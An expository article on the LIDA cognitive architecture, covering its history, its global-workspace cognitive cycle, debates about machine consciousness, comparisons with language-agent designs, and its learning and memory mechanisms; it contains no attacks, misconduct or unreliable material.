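# The LIDA cognitive architecture and its cognitive cycle

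## Where LIDA came from and what it means by "conscious"

LIDA, short for Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent, is a model of how human, animal and artificial minds work. Stan Franklin (1931–2023), a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, developed it with colleagues there. It is a cognitive architecture, meaning a single design meant to account for everything a mind does, from sensing to acting. It exists as a conceptual model, which the group had described in about seventy-five papers by 2016, and as Java software that implements part of that model. Its central idea comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory (GWT), which holds that mental content becomes conscious when it wins a competition and becomes available to the mind's many specialised processes. LIDA turns the theory into a cognitive cycle with three brief phases, which are understanding, attending,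 and a combined phase of acting and learning. The cycle repeats for as long as the agent runs.

Franklin was a native of Memphis. According to the University of Memphis' *Academic World of Stan Franklin*, he earned his first degree at the city's university in 1959 and a doctorate at UCLA in 1963, and he taught at the University of Florida, the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur and Carnegie Mellon before and between his years in Memphis. At Memphis he founded the Cognitive Computing Research Group, the home of LIDA. The D in the name originally stood for "Distribution", a US Navy term that was carried over from a program that found new postings for sailors. Some later texts, including one of the group's 2022 papers, expand it as "Decision".

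### Agents, minds and "What do I do next?"

Franklin's account of mind starts with the question of what separates an agent from an ordinary program. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed ten definitions then in use and objected that some of them let in nearly everything. If an agent is anything that perceives and acts on an environment, and input counts as perceiving and output as acting, then every program is an agent. They gave a stricter definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output normally has no effect on its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until called again. A spell checker that corrects text as the writer types might well qualify. A thermostat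 also qualifies, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as a risk of committing to a definition.

Franklin defines a mind as the control structure of such an agent. *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2016) describes the agent's main task as repeatedly answering the question "What do I do next?" The definition doesn't mention experience, so a thermostat's control structure would count as a mind of the most trivial sort (Franklin and Graesser put a question mark after "mind") without implying that the thermostat feels anything. The tutorial treats minds as virtual machines that can run on a brain or a computer, and it takes no position on whether the brain has parts that match LIDA's modules.

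Franklin wanted to model everything at once because of this view of mind. What an agent does next depends on what it perceives, remembers, wants and attends to, and a model of memory alone cannot explain how these combine. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told psychologists in 1973 that they could not play twenty questions with nature and win, meaning that a long run of experiments, each settling one small issue, would not add up to a theory of the mind. The memory researcher Douglas Hintzman repeated the point in 2011, arguing that theories that neatly explain single laboratory tasks do not generalise to memory as a whole. Franklin and colleagues grant that narrow models have been very useful, but object that the relations between them are often hard to discover afterwards.

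The drawback of breadth is that a model with more than a dozen interacting modules has many adjustable parameters, and with enough of them it can fit almost any single result. In *The Mind According to LIDA*, Franklin described the appropriate safeguard, which is to find one set of internal parameters that stays constant while LIDA-based programs reproduce the results of different experiments. Newell's argument is a reason to attempt a model of the whole mind, but it doesn't support any particular model until that model has passed a test of this kind.

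### From e-mail clerk to Navy detailer

The work began with Virtual Mattie, or VMattie, a clerical agent that received and sent e-mail and is the subject of a 1996 paper listed in the Cognitive Computing Research Group's bibliography, *Papers*. Its successor, "Conscious" Mattie or CMattie, added a global workspace. *Realizing "Consciousness" In Software Agents* (Bogner, 1999), a doctoral dissertation that Franklin supervised, presents the reusable software framework behind CMattie as the first design and implementation of Baars's theory. By July 1999 the framework had about 60,000 lines of code.

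Baars's theory was psychological and left out most of the details a programmer needs. Myles Bogner and his colleagues had to settle those details themselves, and Bogner proposed treating many of their decisions as hypotheses about human consciousness for cognitive scientists and neuroscientists to examine. LIDA's developers have since taken a similar approach. The method is reasonable as long as someone runs the experiments, because a design choice that makes a program work may have been made only for the programmer's convenience.

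IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, had a harder job. When a sailor's tour of duty ends, the Navy assigns the sailor to a new post. It calls this process distribution, and it employed about 280 people, known as detailers, to do it. Franklin's 2003 paper *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* describes how IDA automated the detailer's role. The program read a sailor's email, looked up the personnel record and searched the Navy's list of vacancies. It scored each candidate job with a weighted sum, in which each issue, such as moving costs, and each of about sixty policies had its own function and weight. Then it built a timeline for the job, including leave, travel and any training, and calculated by how many months the sailor would miss the arrival window. Finally, it wrote to the sailor with an offer and negotiated, sometimes over half a dozen messages. According to Franklin,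 IDA could do everything a detailer did except write the final orders.

However, he could report no exchanges with sailors who were really looking for a post. Two years into a five-year project, the Navy changed course toward a system in which each of more than 300,000 sailors would have a personal agent, and human detailers played the sailors in IDA's tests. The evidence for IDA's competence is therefore a developer's account of staged correspondence. The detailers knew the job thoroughly, which gives the tests some value, but they had no personal stake in the postings.

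IDA's programmers had also put its knowledge in by hand. They had fitted it to one community of sailors, the aircraft technicians, and originally planned to repeat the work for every other community. The "L" in LIDA stands for "learning", the alternative to this hand-fitting. In *LIDA*, Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2007) set out three kinds: perceptual learning of new objects and categories, episodic learning of events, and procedural learning of new actions. They expected a program or robot with this architecture to go through a developmental period, as an infant does, and to work out its own catalogue of what is in its world. CMattie's design had already included a learning module.

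### Global workspace theory, by way of a job offer

Baars supposes that a mind consists of a great many small, specialised processes, nearly all of them unconscious, with little communication between them. He compared the global workspace to a classroom blackboard or a community's television station (quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes*, 2009). Many of these processes can receive what appears in the workspace, but only a little can appear at a time.

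In Franklin's software, the specialists are codelets, small pieces of code that each wait for their own conditions and then do one task. The term comes from Copycat, an analogy-making program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell. Codelets, like most items in these systems, have a numerical activation. LIDA distinguishes current activation, which measures how relevant an item is to the present situation, from base-level activation, which measures how useful it has been in the past. Both decay, and an item drops out of the system when the activation that governs its survival falls below a threshold.

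IDA's choice of a job to offer illustrates the theory. Once the program has built timelines for several jobs, attention codelets, which propose content for broadcast, monitor the results, each with its own preferences. One that strongly favors low moving costs might find that the second job is inexpensive and has a good overall score, although the Navy gives it low priority and the timing is poor. This codelet forms a coalition with the codelets that carry this information, and raises its own activation to improve the coalition's chances against competing coalitions. If the coalition wins, the system broadcasts its content to all codelets. Most do nothing with it, but the timekeeper codelet starts counting. Another codelet, which prefers high-priority jobs, may form its own coalition to get an objection broadcast. If the system broadcasts no objection or rival proposal before the time runs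 out, the timekeeper marks the job as one to offer.

Franklin took this procedure from William James by way of Baars. James held that any idea for an action that comes to mind leads to the action unless it provokes an opposing idea. Two codelets could keep proposing the same two jobs in turn forever, so IDA lowers a codelet's activation each time it repeats a proposal, and the timekeeper allows less time as the process goes on.

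Franklin and colleagues reason that the competition should have only one winner because messages broadcast in parallel would tend to overwrite one another. The winner's content goes to the whole system to solve what they call the relevance problem. In a new situation, the system cannot determine beforehand which processes will be useful, and with a broadcast it doesn't need to, because the useful ones respond by themselves. LIDA distinguishes its "workspace", a preconscious area where the model assembles its picture of the present, from the "global workspace", where the competition and broadcast take place.

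### Functional consciousness and the question of experience

Franklin and his students used "conscious", in quotation marks, to describe any software agent that implements Baars's theory. Later papers use the term "functional consciousness". A content is functionally conscious when the system broadcasts it, making it available for action and learning. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or be in pain. Franklin and colleagues claim functional consciousness for LIDA and state in a footnote that the model "makes no claims regarding phenomenal consciousness".

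Franklin went further than Bogner, who had declared the sentience of such agents beyond the scope of his dissertation. In *"Conscious" Software Agents*, an undated abstract from the IDA years, Franklin asked whether IDA was sentient. He conceded that IDA had no self, but believed that one could be added, and he thought the program could be made to report its "experiences". He then asked how anyone would support or deny the claim that it was truly conscious. In "IDA: A Conscious Artifact?" (2003), he took up a suggestion by a researcher named Harvey that the only thing missing is a change in the observers' attitude. *Franklin quotes* (2009), a University at Buffalo page from a course on theories of consciousness, reproduces the paper's conclusion. Franklin expected software agents and robots to become so capable and communicative that people would simply assume they were conscious, after which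 the issue would "no longer be relevant".

That prediction is about people, and it could come true even if the machine had no experience at all. Over the following years Franklin and his co-authors also looked for what the machine itself might lack. He published "A Phenomenally Conscious Robot?" with Baars and Uma Ramamurthy in 2008, and a 2009 paper by the same three and Sidney D'Mello names two candidates in its title, "perceptual stability and self". The interest in stability goes back to Bjorn Merker, whose work Franklin had discussed in a 2005 commentary. A moving animal changes its own sensory input with every step, so it needs some way to perceive the world as stable. Another 2009 paper, with Ramamurthy, concerned architectures that would support both functional and phenomenal consciousness, and one with Baars was titled "Consciousness is computational".

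In a survey of the field, Gamez (2008) distinguished people who model the cognitive characteristics of consciousness from people who want to create phenomenal states in machines. LIDA, as the 2016 tutorial describes it, belongs to the first group's work, though its principal author also belonged at least partly to the second group.

Franklin based his argument for crossing over on a comparison with animals. Mammals share with people many features that go with consciousness. In a 2009 paper with D'Mello, he asked why, if these shared features make it reasonable to regard all mammals as conscious, we should not extend this to artificial systems "that process information in much the same way". The Buffalo course notes contain the obvious objection that this assumes experience depends on function and not on physical make-up. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman, for example, attributed experience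 to neuropil, the dense tangle of fibres between nerve-cell bodies. The objection is strong because mammals resemble one another in both tissue and processing, so their case cannot show which resemblance matters. It is also awkward for LIDA, since Franklin relied on Freeman's work on brain dynamics to connect the model with neuroscience.

The group opened its assumptions to debate in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Conceptual Commitments of the LIDA Model of Cognition*, Franklin, Strain and colleagues (2014) asked which assumptions of this kind are essential to building generally intelligent agents. *Conceptual Commitments of AGI Systems* (Dindo, Marshall and colleagues, 2014) introduced six commentaries, including Antonio Chella's "LIDA, Committed to Consciousness". Steve Strain and Franklin wrote a joint reply to the commentators.

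In 2024, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that if global workspace theory is the correct theory of phenomenal consciousness, language agents might easily be made conscious, if they are not already. Language agents are programs that combine a large language model with a memory and with means of planning and acting. The argument depends on the theory being correct, and on reading it as a statement of what experience requires, in functional terms that a machine could meet. On that reading, Franklin's official neutrality is hard to maintain, because a running LIDA agent has the competition and the broadcast by design and would seem to be at least as good a candidate for consciousness as a language agent.

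The best reply is to deny that broadcast is enough for conscious experience. Baars's wording allows this, since he wrote that conscious experience is "closely associated with" a global workspace, and the University at Buffalo course notes emphasize "associated with". A process may accompany experience in people without being able to produce it in a machine. Franklin and colleagues were similarly careful in 2007, offering the correspondence between broadcast and phenomenal consciousness as a hypothesis about humans.

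In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, Schubert imagines human "sensory mimics", people who in certain senses have access only to symbolic, propositional information. Such a person might receive the statement that a tomato is red, and could repeat it, remember it and pick out the ripe one, without any experience resembling seeing red. Schubert uses the case to argue against the view that a machine should be called conscious if it behaves enough like a human, which is very nearly what Franklin expected people to conclude. The case also counts against treating broadcast as sufficient for consciousness, because a global workspace can distribute a statement as easily as anything else.

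IDA was entirely a mimic of this sort, because it sensed only strings of characters. LIDA is less open to this criticism because its designers allow only perceptual symbols, which are representations that trace back to the agent's own senses. This answers the complaint about bare statements. But a chain of nodes leading back to a camera is still a fact about how the system functions, so someone who doubts that function is enough for experience has no reason to be satisfied with it.

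## One cycle, from stimulus to action

Each LIDA cognitive cycle begins with a stimulus and ends with at most one chosen action. In Franklin and colleagues' 2014 overview, the understanding phase builds a picture of the situation. In a complex environment, this picture contains too much for the agent to act on at once, so the attending phase selects a portion of it and broadcasts that portion. The last phase uses the broadcast to choose and carry out an action, and the agent learns at the same time.

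### Understanding the situation

Stimuli from outside the agent and from its own body enter sensory memory, which in humans would hold them for some tens of milliseconds. Feature detectors there respond to simple properties such as a colour or a sound, and pass activation to perceptual associative memory (PAM), LIDA's recognition memory. PAM is a network of nodes and links. The nodes represent features, objects, categories, actions, events and feelings, and the links represent relations such as membership, cause and location. Each event has its own node, with links from the nodes for the actor, the action and the thing acted on. The nodes have no labels, so a node's meaning depends on its connections, which lead back to the senses.

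Activation spreads through this network from simple features to the objects and events they belong to. A node's total activation combines its current and base-level activation. When this total exceeds a threshold, the system copies the node into the workspace. The copied nodes and links make up the percept, which joins the current situational model, the part of the workspace that represents what is happening now. In the 2014 account, sensory information reaches this model mainly through PAM. In the 2016 tutorial, Franklin and colleagues add a direct route from sensory memory, so the model can include a shape that PAM fails to recognise.

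Anything that enters the current situational model cues the agent's longer-term memories. Transient episodic memory holds events for a few hours or a day, such as where someone parked this morning. Declarative memory holds lasting events and facts, and spatial memory holds the layout of places. Each returns "local associations", which are memories connected with the cue, and these become cues themselves. The model's contents decay over tens of seconds, which keeps it from filling up.

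Structure-building codelets add what neither the senses nor memory supplied. One may link an object to a category, and another may link it to an action it makes possible. A third may link a new event in the current situational model to a plausible cause in the conscious contents queue, the workspace's record of the last few tens of broadcasts. The activation of a new structure depends on the activation of its raw materials, how well they match the codelet's task, and how often the codelet's earlier products have reached the broadcast. These codelets build whenever they find suitable materials, and most of what they build decays without becoming part of a broadcast.

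The result is an updated current situational model. It contains memories, plans and imagined scenes as well as perceptions, so each structure must be marked as real or as some form of virtual. Otherwise, an agent that imagined drinking a glass of water might treat its thirst as quenched.

### Attending to one part of it

The tutorial describes four types of attention codelet, which all monitor the current situational model. The default attention codelet picks up whatever is most active, but can give it only modest support. Specific attention codelets look for content that matches a particular concern the agent has learned. Expectation codelets watch for the results of a recent action, and intention codelets watch for anything that bears on a current goal. When a codelet finds matching content, it forms a coalition containing that content, sometimes with other codelets, and moves the coalition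 to the global workspace.

The coalition's activation depends on the activation of the content, the base-level activation of the attention codelet, how closely the content matches the codelet's concern, and the time since the last very strong broadcast. The last factor matters because a winning coalition with particularly strong activation puts all the attention codelets into a refractory period. They then assign less activation to new coalitions and recover gradually.

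The coalition with the highest activation wins. The harder design problem was when to hold the competition, since coalitions arrive at irregular times and a better one might always be on its way. The developers have experimented with four triggers, any of which can start it:

- A single coalition arrives with activation above a threshold. This lets something urgent through at once.
- The activations of all the waiting coalitions add up to more than a second, collective threshold. This covers a busy scene in which nothing stands out.
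- No new coalition has arrived for a set time, as in a stable situation.
- No broadcast has occurred for a set time. This is the default trigger, and it keeps broadcasts coming when very little is happening, for example during meditation.

The system then sends the winner's content to almost every module, which completes the attending phase.

### Choosing and carrying out an action

Procedural memory, which stores schemes, is the main recipient of the broadcast where action is concerned. A scheme consists of a context, an action, an expected result, and an activation that estimates how likely the action is to produce that result in that context. When a scheme's context overlaps sufficiently with the broadcast, procedural memory copies the scheme and fills in the details. For example, a general scheme for grasping things becomes a proposal to grasp a particular cup. The developers call the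 copy a behaviour. Its activation reflects the strength of the broadcast content, the scheme's past success, the degree of overlap, and how close the expected result would bring the agent to its goals.

Behaviours then compete in the action selection module, which uses an enhanced version of the behaviour net, a design that the computer scientist Pattie Maes published in 1989. Three kinds of links connect the behaviours in the net. A successor link carries activation forward from a behaviour to another that its result would make possible. A predecessor link carries activation backward from a behaviour whose conditions are not yet met to one that could meet them. A conflictor link carries inhibition from a behaviour to another that would undo one of its conditions. The net can therefore favour a useful preparatory step even when nothing in the broadcast strongly supports it.

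To be chosen, a behaviour must fit the present context and have enough activation. The module chooses when one behaviour's activation passes a threshold, when the combined activation of all behaviours passes another, or when the agent has gone too long without acting. In the last case, the thresholds gradually fall, so a behaviour can pass them more easily. Behaviours left over from earlier cycles can still compete if they have not decayed.

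After the agent selects a behaviour such as "pick up the cup", sensory-motor memory selects a motor plan template, a set of motor commands with the values left blank, and fills in values such as distances and forces from current sensory data. During the movement, new data from sensory memory adjust the commands without passing through the workspace. Franklin and colleagues base this arrangement on David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's proposal that the brain has one visual stream for perception and another for guiding action. Some actions are internal and change a representation in the workspace instead of moving anything. Selecting either kind of action also creates an expectation codelet, which monitors for the outcome.

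### Why only two steps are serial

In LIDA, only the broadcast and the choice of action happen serially. The model has no system clock, and detectors, memories and codelets each run whenever their own conditions are met. The three phases therefore describe the route a piece of content takes through the system. Successive cycles overlap because new stimuli arrive while the agent is still acting on old ones.

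The tutorial contrasts this with a data pipeline, in which each stage waits for the previous one, nothing happens without input, and the same input always gives the same output. In LIDA's workspace, codelets can keep building structures when no stimulus arrives, and what they build depends on what is already there. Franklin and colleagues expect this to help an agent with limited resources cope with rich input, but they acknowledged in 2014 that their programs were not yet advanced enough to test whether parallel, asynchronous operation made any functional difference.

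Broadcasts come one at a time because, in the developers' view, a stable and coherent picture of the world requires it. Action selection is also serial, because an agent with one body cannot carry out incompatible behaviours at once.

The choice of action is also unconscious, which follows from LIDA's design. Only broadcast content is functionally conscious, and the behaviours compete after the broadcast, in a module that does not broadcast its own workings. Conscious content determines which behaviours compete and how strong they are, but the competition itself is unconscious. Franklin and colleagues call this "consciously mediated" action selection. Their example is a driver on a familiar route, who has to see consciously which street is coming up but turns left without thinking about the choice. They also point out that people seldom plan the wording of their next phrase and are occasionally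 surprised by it. These examples make the idea plausible, but they rely on what people notice and remember. A driver who reports no decision might have been briefly aware of one and then forgotten it.

Two other modes depend even less on the broadcast. In an alarm, such as when a car swerves into the driver's lane, PAM recognises the danger and the information goes to procedural memory without waiting for a broadcast. The driver may brake before becoming aware of the car. In automatized action, such as walking along an empty pavement, each step triggers the next.

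### An invented example: milk on the hob

Suppose a cook is chopping onions, with a knife in one hand, while a heavy pan of milk heats on an electric hob. The situation, the numbers and the rule for combining the factors (multiplying them) are all invented.

The milk starts to rise. Feature detectors respond to the movement and the whiteness, activation spreads to the PAM nodes for milk, pan and boiling, and the percept enters the current situational model. It cues a memory of scrubbing burnt milk off the hob. A structure-building codelet adds a causal link between the heat and the rising milk. Meanwhile a phone is buzzing on the table, and the cook is thirsty. Three attention codelets form coalitions:

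| Content of the coalition | Content activation | Codelet's base-level activation | Match | Coalition activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising milk, heavy pan, knife in hand | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Buzzing phone | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Thirst, glass of water | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.28 |

If the threshold for a single coalition is 0.70, the milk coalition triggers a competition as soon as it arrives, and wins. If the milk had only begun to move, with a content activation of 0.6, its coalition would have reached 0.48. The three coalitions would then total 1.14, enough to pass a collective threshold of 1.10, and the milk coalition would still win. If a very strong broadcast had just occurred and the codelets were assigning half their normal activation, the original three coalitions would total 0.69. Neither threshold would be met, and no competition would start until one of the timers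 ran out or a new, stronger coalition arrived.

The broadcast activates two behaviours. "Lift the pan off the hob" has an activation of 0.70, but its context requires two free hands. "Put down the knife" has only 0.35. A third behaviour, "pick up the next onion", remains from the previous cycle with 0.40. Lifting the pan sends 0.30 along a predecessor link to putting down the knife, which would free a hand, and raises its activation to 0.65. Lifting the pan also inhibits picking up an onion, which would occupy the other hand, and lowers its activation to 0.15. Putting down the knife now exceeds the selection threshold of 0.60, so the cook does that. Sensory-motor memory determines where the worktop is and how far to move the arm, and an expectation codelet monitors for two free hands. Lifting the pan is still highly active and can be selected in the next cycle.

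### Deliberation takes many cycles

LIDA uses a sequence of cycles for decisions in which a person weighs one option against another, which the cook did not do. IDA used the same procedure, taken from William James, to choose which job to offer. Franklin and colleagues illustrate it with a thirsty person who thinks of drinking orange juice, then objects that it is too sweet. The person considers a beer instead, but it is too early in the day. The person then thinks that the juice is more nutritious and, having no further objection, decides to drink it.

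In LIDA, attention codelets act as proposers, objectors and supporters. Each proposal, objection or supporting thought needs its own broadcast, so it takes at least one cycle. The first proposal also activates a special deliberation scheme in procedural memory. If the resulting behaviour wins in action selection, its first step is an internal action that puts a node for "let's drink orange juice" into the workspace. A timer then starts, as in IDA. According to the tutorial, an objection stops the timer, a supporting thought restarts it, and a rival proposal gets its own timer. If a proposal's timer runs out, the proposal becomes a goal, which normally reaches the broadcast too and recruits schemes for getting the juice.

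Deliberation in this design is therefore a series of ordinary cycles, each with its own unconscious choice of action. The tutorial contrasts this with Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, one fast and one slow, because LIDA's slow mode is built from its fast one. The design also avoids an infinite regress, because deliberation starts with an unconscious choice. If every choice had to be conscious, considering the juice would first require a conscious decision to consider it, that decision would require another, and so on.

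LIDA keeps IDA's two safeguards against endless debate, weaker proposers and shorter time limits. Franklin and colleagues also propose a metacognitive process, which monitors the agent's own thinking and picks an alternative if the debate has lasted too long. They describe all three safeguards as hypothetical. The two from IDA limit repetition of the same options, but new objections could keep prolonging the debate, which is a reason to add the metacognitive process. None of the safeguards ensures a good decision, since a sound proposal could lose activation simply because it has come up often.

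Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure*, argue that repeating selection and broadcast has a more general benefit. A fixed pipeline runs its modules in an order a designer chose beforehand, while a workspace lets the same modules run in any order, because each broadcast affects which module contributes next. In their example, a robot is exploring a room by alternating object detection and route planning when it starts bumping into people. Broadcasting the problem can bring in a module that detects humans, without a new pipeline. The argument is theoretical, and it depends on good selection, because a system that keeps broadcasting the wrong things can run its modules in a useless order.

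### What separates a workspace from a message channel

Many programs built around large language models now let several components share messages, which can look like a broadcast. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared the mechanisms of ten older cognitive architectures with those of modern language agents. They argue that a message bus only transports content, whereas a workspace like LIDA's must also limit how much gets in at a time, make contents compete for the space, select a winner, and make the winner widely available. They also require the system to learn from the results of admitting one content over another.

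Without scarcity, the other requirements would have little point. If every message reached every component, the cook's system would receive the milk, the phone and the thirst together, and each component would have to select which to deal with. LIDA instead makes one selection for all the components, which lasts for one cycle.

The closest match Fan and Lan found among language agents was Global Workspace Agents, which Shang (2026) based explicitly on Baars's theory in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*. It runs in "cognitive ticks" of four phases. First, an attention agent retrieves relevant material from long-term memory. A generator agent then produces several candidate thoughts, and a critic agent scores each from −5 to +5. Next, a "meta" agent picks the winning thought and decides whether to answer the user or keep thinking. Finally, the system writes the winning thought into short-term memory,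 where it becomes part of the state the agents receive in the next tick.

This is recognisably LIDA's cycle, and the option to keep thinking lets the system deliberate over many ticks. The competition is quite different, though. In LIDA, separate codelets put forward coalitions, and the one with the highest number wins. In Shang's system, a single generator writes all the candidates and the meta agent may overrule the critic's scores, so the outcome depends on a language model's judgement. The timing also differs, since every phase in Shang's system must finish before the next tick begins.

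Both designs have a way to counter repetitive thinking. LIDA weakens a proposer that repeats itself. Shang's system uses entropy, *H*, to measure how varied its recent thoughts have been. It then sets the generator's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to *T* = *T*<sub>base</sub> + *α*e<sup>−*βH*</sup>, where *α* is the largest possible increase and *β* controls how fast the increase shrinks as *H* grows. When the thoughts become repetitive, *H* falls and the generator's output becomes more random. This should produce new ideas, though not necessarily better ones, and Shang reports no experiments that would show whether it helps.

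Fan and Lan find limited working space, selection and broadcast in Global Workspace Agents, but no learning from outcomes about what to admit to that space. Other systems in their review learn which agents or connections to include in a team, but none combines that learning with this kind of broadcast cycle. Fan and Lan's ratings are provisional and come from a single coder. Their criteria are more useful, because anyone can apply them to a new system.

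Even a system that meets all the criteria may make little use of what it broadcasts. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces a test for this and applies it to small trained networks. In one case, a network's first module holds the fact that Jeff has the football, and its second module holds the facts that Jeff is in the room and Bill is in the hospital. The test replaces the first module's message with one from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The network is then asked where the football is. It will answer "room" if it ignores the message, "kitchen" if it merely passes on the other story's answer, and "hospital" only if its second module combines the message with the facts it already holds.

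In a language model of 6.9 million parameters whose modules could communicate only through a workspace, the swap produced the combined answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap. Other networks failed the test. In one design, a single module could read all the facts, and the network still answered 2,017 of 2,048 questions correctly when the researchers blanked out every broadcast. Two further networks differed only in their training data, and one combined the message with its own knowledge while the other only relayed the answer.

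The successful model broadcasts a weighted mixture of its modules' messages, so it has no single winner in LIDA's sense. He and Wu also found that modules still used the broadcast when every message had a fixed, equal weight. The receiving modules in these networks could therefore use a broadcast without competition or a single winner, though both may be essential to what Fan and Lan call a workspace.

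## How LIDA learns and how much of it has been built

The broadcast that recruits actions in a LIDA agent also drives its learning. Each memory stores the parts of the broadcast that fit its kind of data. When the cook becomes conscious of the rising milk, PAM can gain a link between a hot pan and boiling over, transient episodic memory records the event, and the attention codelet that put the milk forward grows stronger. The three original kinds of learning (perceptual, episodic and procedural) run continuously, as D'Mello, Franklin and colleagues explained in *A Cognitive Science Based Machine Learning Architecture* (2006). The developers later added three more.

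| Kind of learning | What LIDA stores | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Nodes and links for features, objects, categories, events and feelings | PAM |
| Episodic | Events, with what happened, where and when | Transient episodic memory, later declarative memory |
| Procedural | Schemes | Procedural memory |
| Attentional | Attention codelets | Attentional memory |
| Spatial | Maps of places and the objects in them | Spatial memory |
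| Sensorimotor | Motor commands that worked in a given context | Sensory-motor memory |

### What each memory gains

LIDA can learn by adding a new representation, which the developers call instructionalist learning, or by strengthening an old one, which they call selectionist learning. For example, structure-building codelets assemble new nodes and links in the workspace, and PAM stores them only if they reach the broadcast. The same broadcast raises the base-level activation of every familiar PAM node it contains.

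Events go first to transient episodic memory. Those that have not faded pass into declarative memory offline, which Franklin and colleagues say happens in people during REM sleep. An old memory can grow stronger the same way, because recalling it may bring it back to the broadcast, and transient episodic memory then records it again. Through interference, some events lose the details of where and when they happened and remain as facts.

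Procedural learning depends on an action's outcome, which an expectation codelet tries to bring to the broadcast. If the feelings attached to the outcome are positive on balance, the scheme's base-level activation rises, and that of other schemes with the same expected result rises slightly. If the feelings are negative, the scheme's activation falls. LIDA forms a new scheme by copying an old one and adding or deleting part of its context or result. A cook who burns a hand on the pan might gain a scheme whose context includes a cloth, and would keep the original scheme.

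A scheme's base-level activation is supposed to estimate how likely the action is to produce the expected result, but this rule lowers it when the result is unpleasant. For example, grabbing a hot handle reliably causes a burn, yet the rule would lower that scheme's activation because the burn is unpleasant. In the doctoral dissertation *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition* (Memphis, 2023), Kugele avoids this problem by treating base-level activation as a measure of reliability and attaching desirability to the nodes for events.

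Attentional learning starts from the default attention codelet. When its coalition wins, LIDA creates a specific codelet that looks for the most active part of the coalition's content. An agent that once noticed the milk only because it moved would then have a codelet for rising milk. Later wins strengthen the new codelet. An expectation codelet can also become a permanent attention codelet, gaining activation when its expectation comes true and losing it otherwise.

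For spatial learning, LIDA distinguishes an object's position relative to the agent, which changes with every step, from its position on a map of the surroundings. LIDA stores only the map in long-term memory, and only after a broadcast. Sensorimotor learning uses reinforcement to improve motor commands. This learning also depends on conscious content, although the commands run without it.

### Learning almost everything and forgetting most of it

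Franklin and colleagues call LIDA's learning "profligate" because the system stores new material even when there is little reason to. Later experience reinforces some of these representations, and the activation of the rest decays, often along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, until LIDA removes them.

In an invented example, a node's base-level activation is *b* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), where *x* is a running score. A new node starts at *x* = −1, which gives *b* = 0.27. Each day lowers *x* by 0.5, each further broadcast containing the node raises it by 1, and PAM removes the node once *b* is below 0.05. If no further broadcast contains the node, *b* falls to 0.18, 0.12 and 0.08 over three days. On the fourth day *b* reaches 0.047 and PAM removes the node.

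Each further broadcast lets the node last two more days without reinforcement. After 1,000 of them it would last more than five years, and *b* would stay above 0.99 until roughly the last two weeks. Franklin and colleagues likewise expect some entries to decay so slowly that they never seem to fade. In PAM, base-level activation also decays more slowly the further a node lies from the edge of the network, so abstract nodes last longer.

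Decay makes profligate learning practical. At ten broadcasts a second, a person awake for sixteen hours would have 576,000 a day, and a memory that kept everything would grow without limit. With the invented numbers, PAM would never hold more than about four days' worth of nodes that had appeared only once, because old ones would vanish as fast as new ones arrived. The agent also doesn't have to judge in advance what will matter, because it can store a candidate and wait to see whether it comes up again.

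This test measures how often something comes up, so it can miss important things that happen rarely. A person who has seen one kitchen fire should still remember it a week later, even without seeing another. LIDA therefore also uses feelings to strengthen such memories.

### How sparse distributed memory recalls an event

LIDA's software stores events in sparse distributed memory, a design that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. In its basic form, the memory represents an event as a long string of ones and zeros, which also serves as the event's address. It has a fixed set of storage locations scattered at random among the possible addresses, and each location has a counter for every position in the string. To store an event, it updates every location whose address is similar enough, adding one to the counter for each position that holds a 1 and subtracting one for each 0. To recall the event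 from a partial or noisy cue, it adds up the counters at the locations near the cue and takes the majority value for each position. Repeating this with the result as the new cue usually leads to the stored event if the first cue was close enough.

Because many events share the same counters, their common features reinforce one another and their differences tend to cancel. This fits Franklin and colleagues' example of a driver who uses the same parking garage every day. The garage becomes easy to recall but the individual spaces blur together, so LIDA also needs its transient episodic memory. The developers also use the design to explain the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a cue seems close to a memory but fails to retrieve it.

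### Feelings as motives and as aids to learning

LIDA uses feelings and emotions, rather than built-in drives, to motivate action and help the agent learn. Franklin and colleagues gave them these roles as early as 2007. Each feeling is a node in PAM with a fixed positive or negative sign, and its activation measures the feeling's current strength. Thirst is a negative node that responds to the body's fluid balance. An emotion is a feeling with cognitive content, such as fear of an approaching truck. Special structure-building codelets attach emotions to events after assessing factors such as whether an event affects the agent's goals and whether the agent can cope with it.

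Feelings affect several stages of the cycle. A feeling node adds activation to any coalition that contains it, so a frightening event is more likely to reach the broadcast. If the feeling also appears in a scheme's context, it raises that scheme's activation. A thirsty agent can therefore favour any of several ways of getting a drink without a separate rule for each.

Kugele distinguishes liking from wanting, following work on the brain by Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge. Liking is the immediate response to an event, and wanting is the attraction to it beforehand. The agent learns to want something by tracking changes in its feelings. If thirst drops after the agent drinks water, a codelet creates a positive link between thirst and drinking. If thirst rises after exercise, the link between thirst and exercise is negative. These links make the value of an event depend on the agent's current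 state, so water attracts a thirsty agent more than one that has just drunk.

Stronger feelings also produce stronger learning, so a single fire could leave a lasting memory. Beyond some point, however, more arousal interferes with learning. The developers take this inverted U from a 1908 study by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson. The addition is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test. Unless someone specifies where the curve turns, the model is consistent with either a vivid or a poor memory of a terrifying event.

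### Does learning require consciousness?

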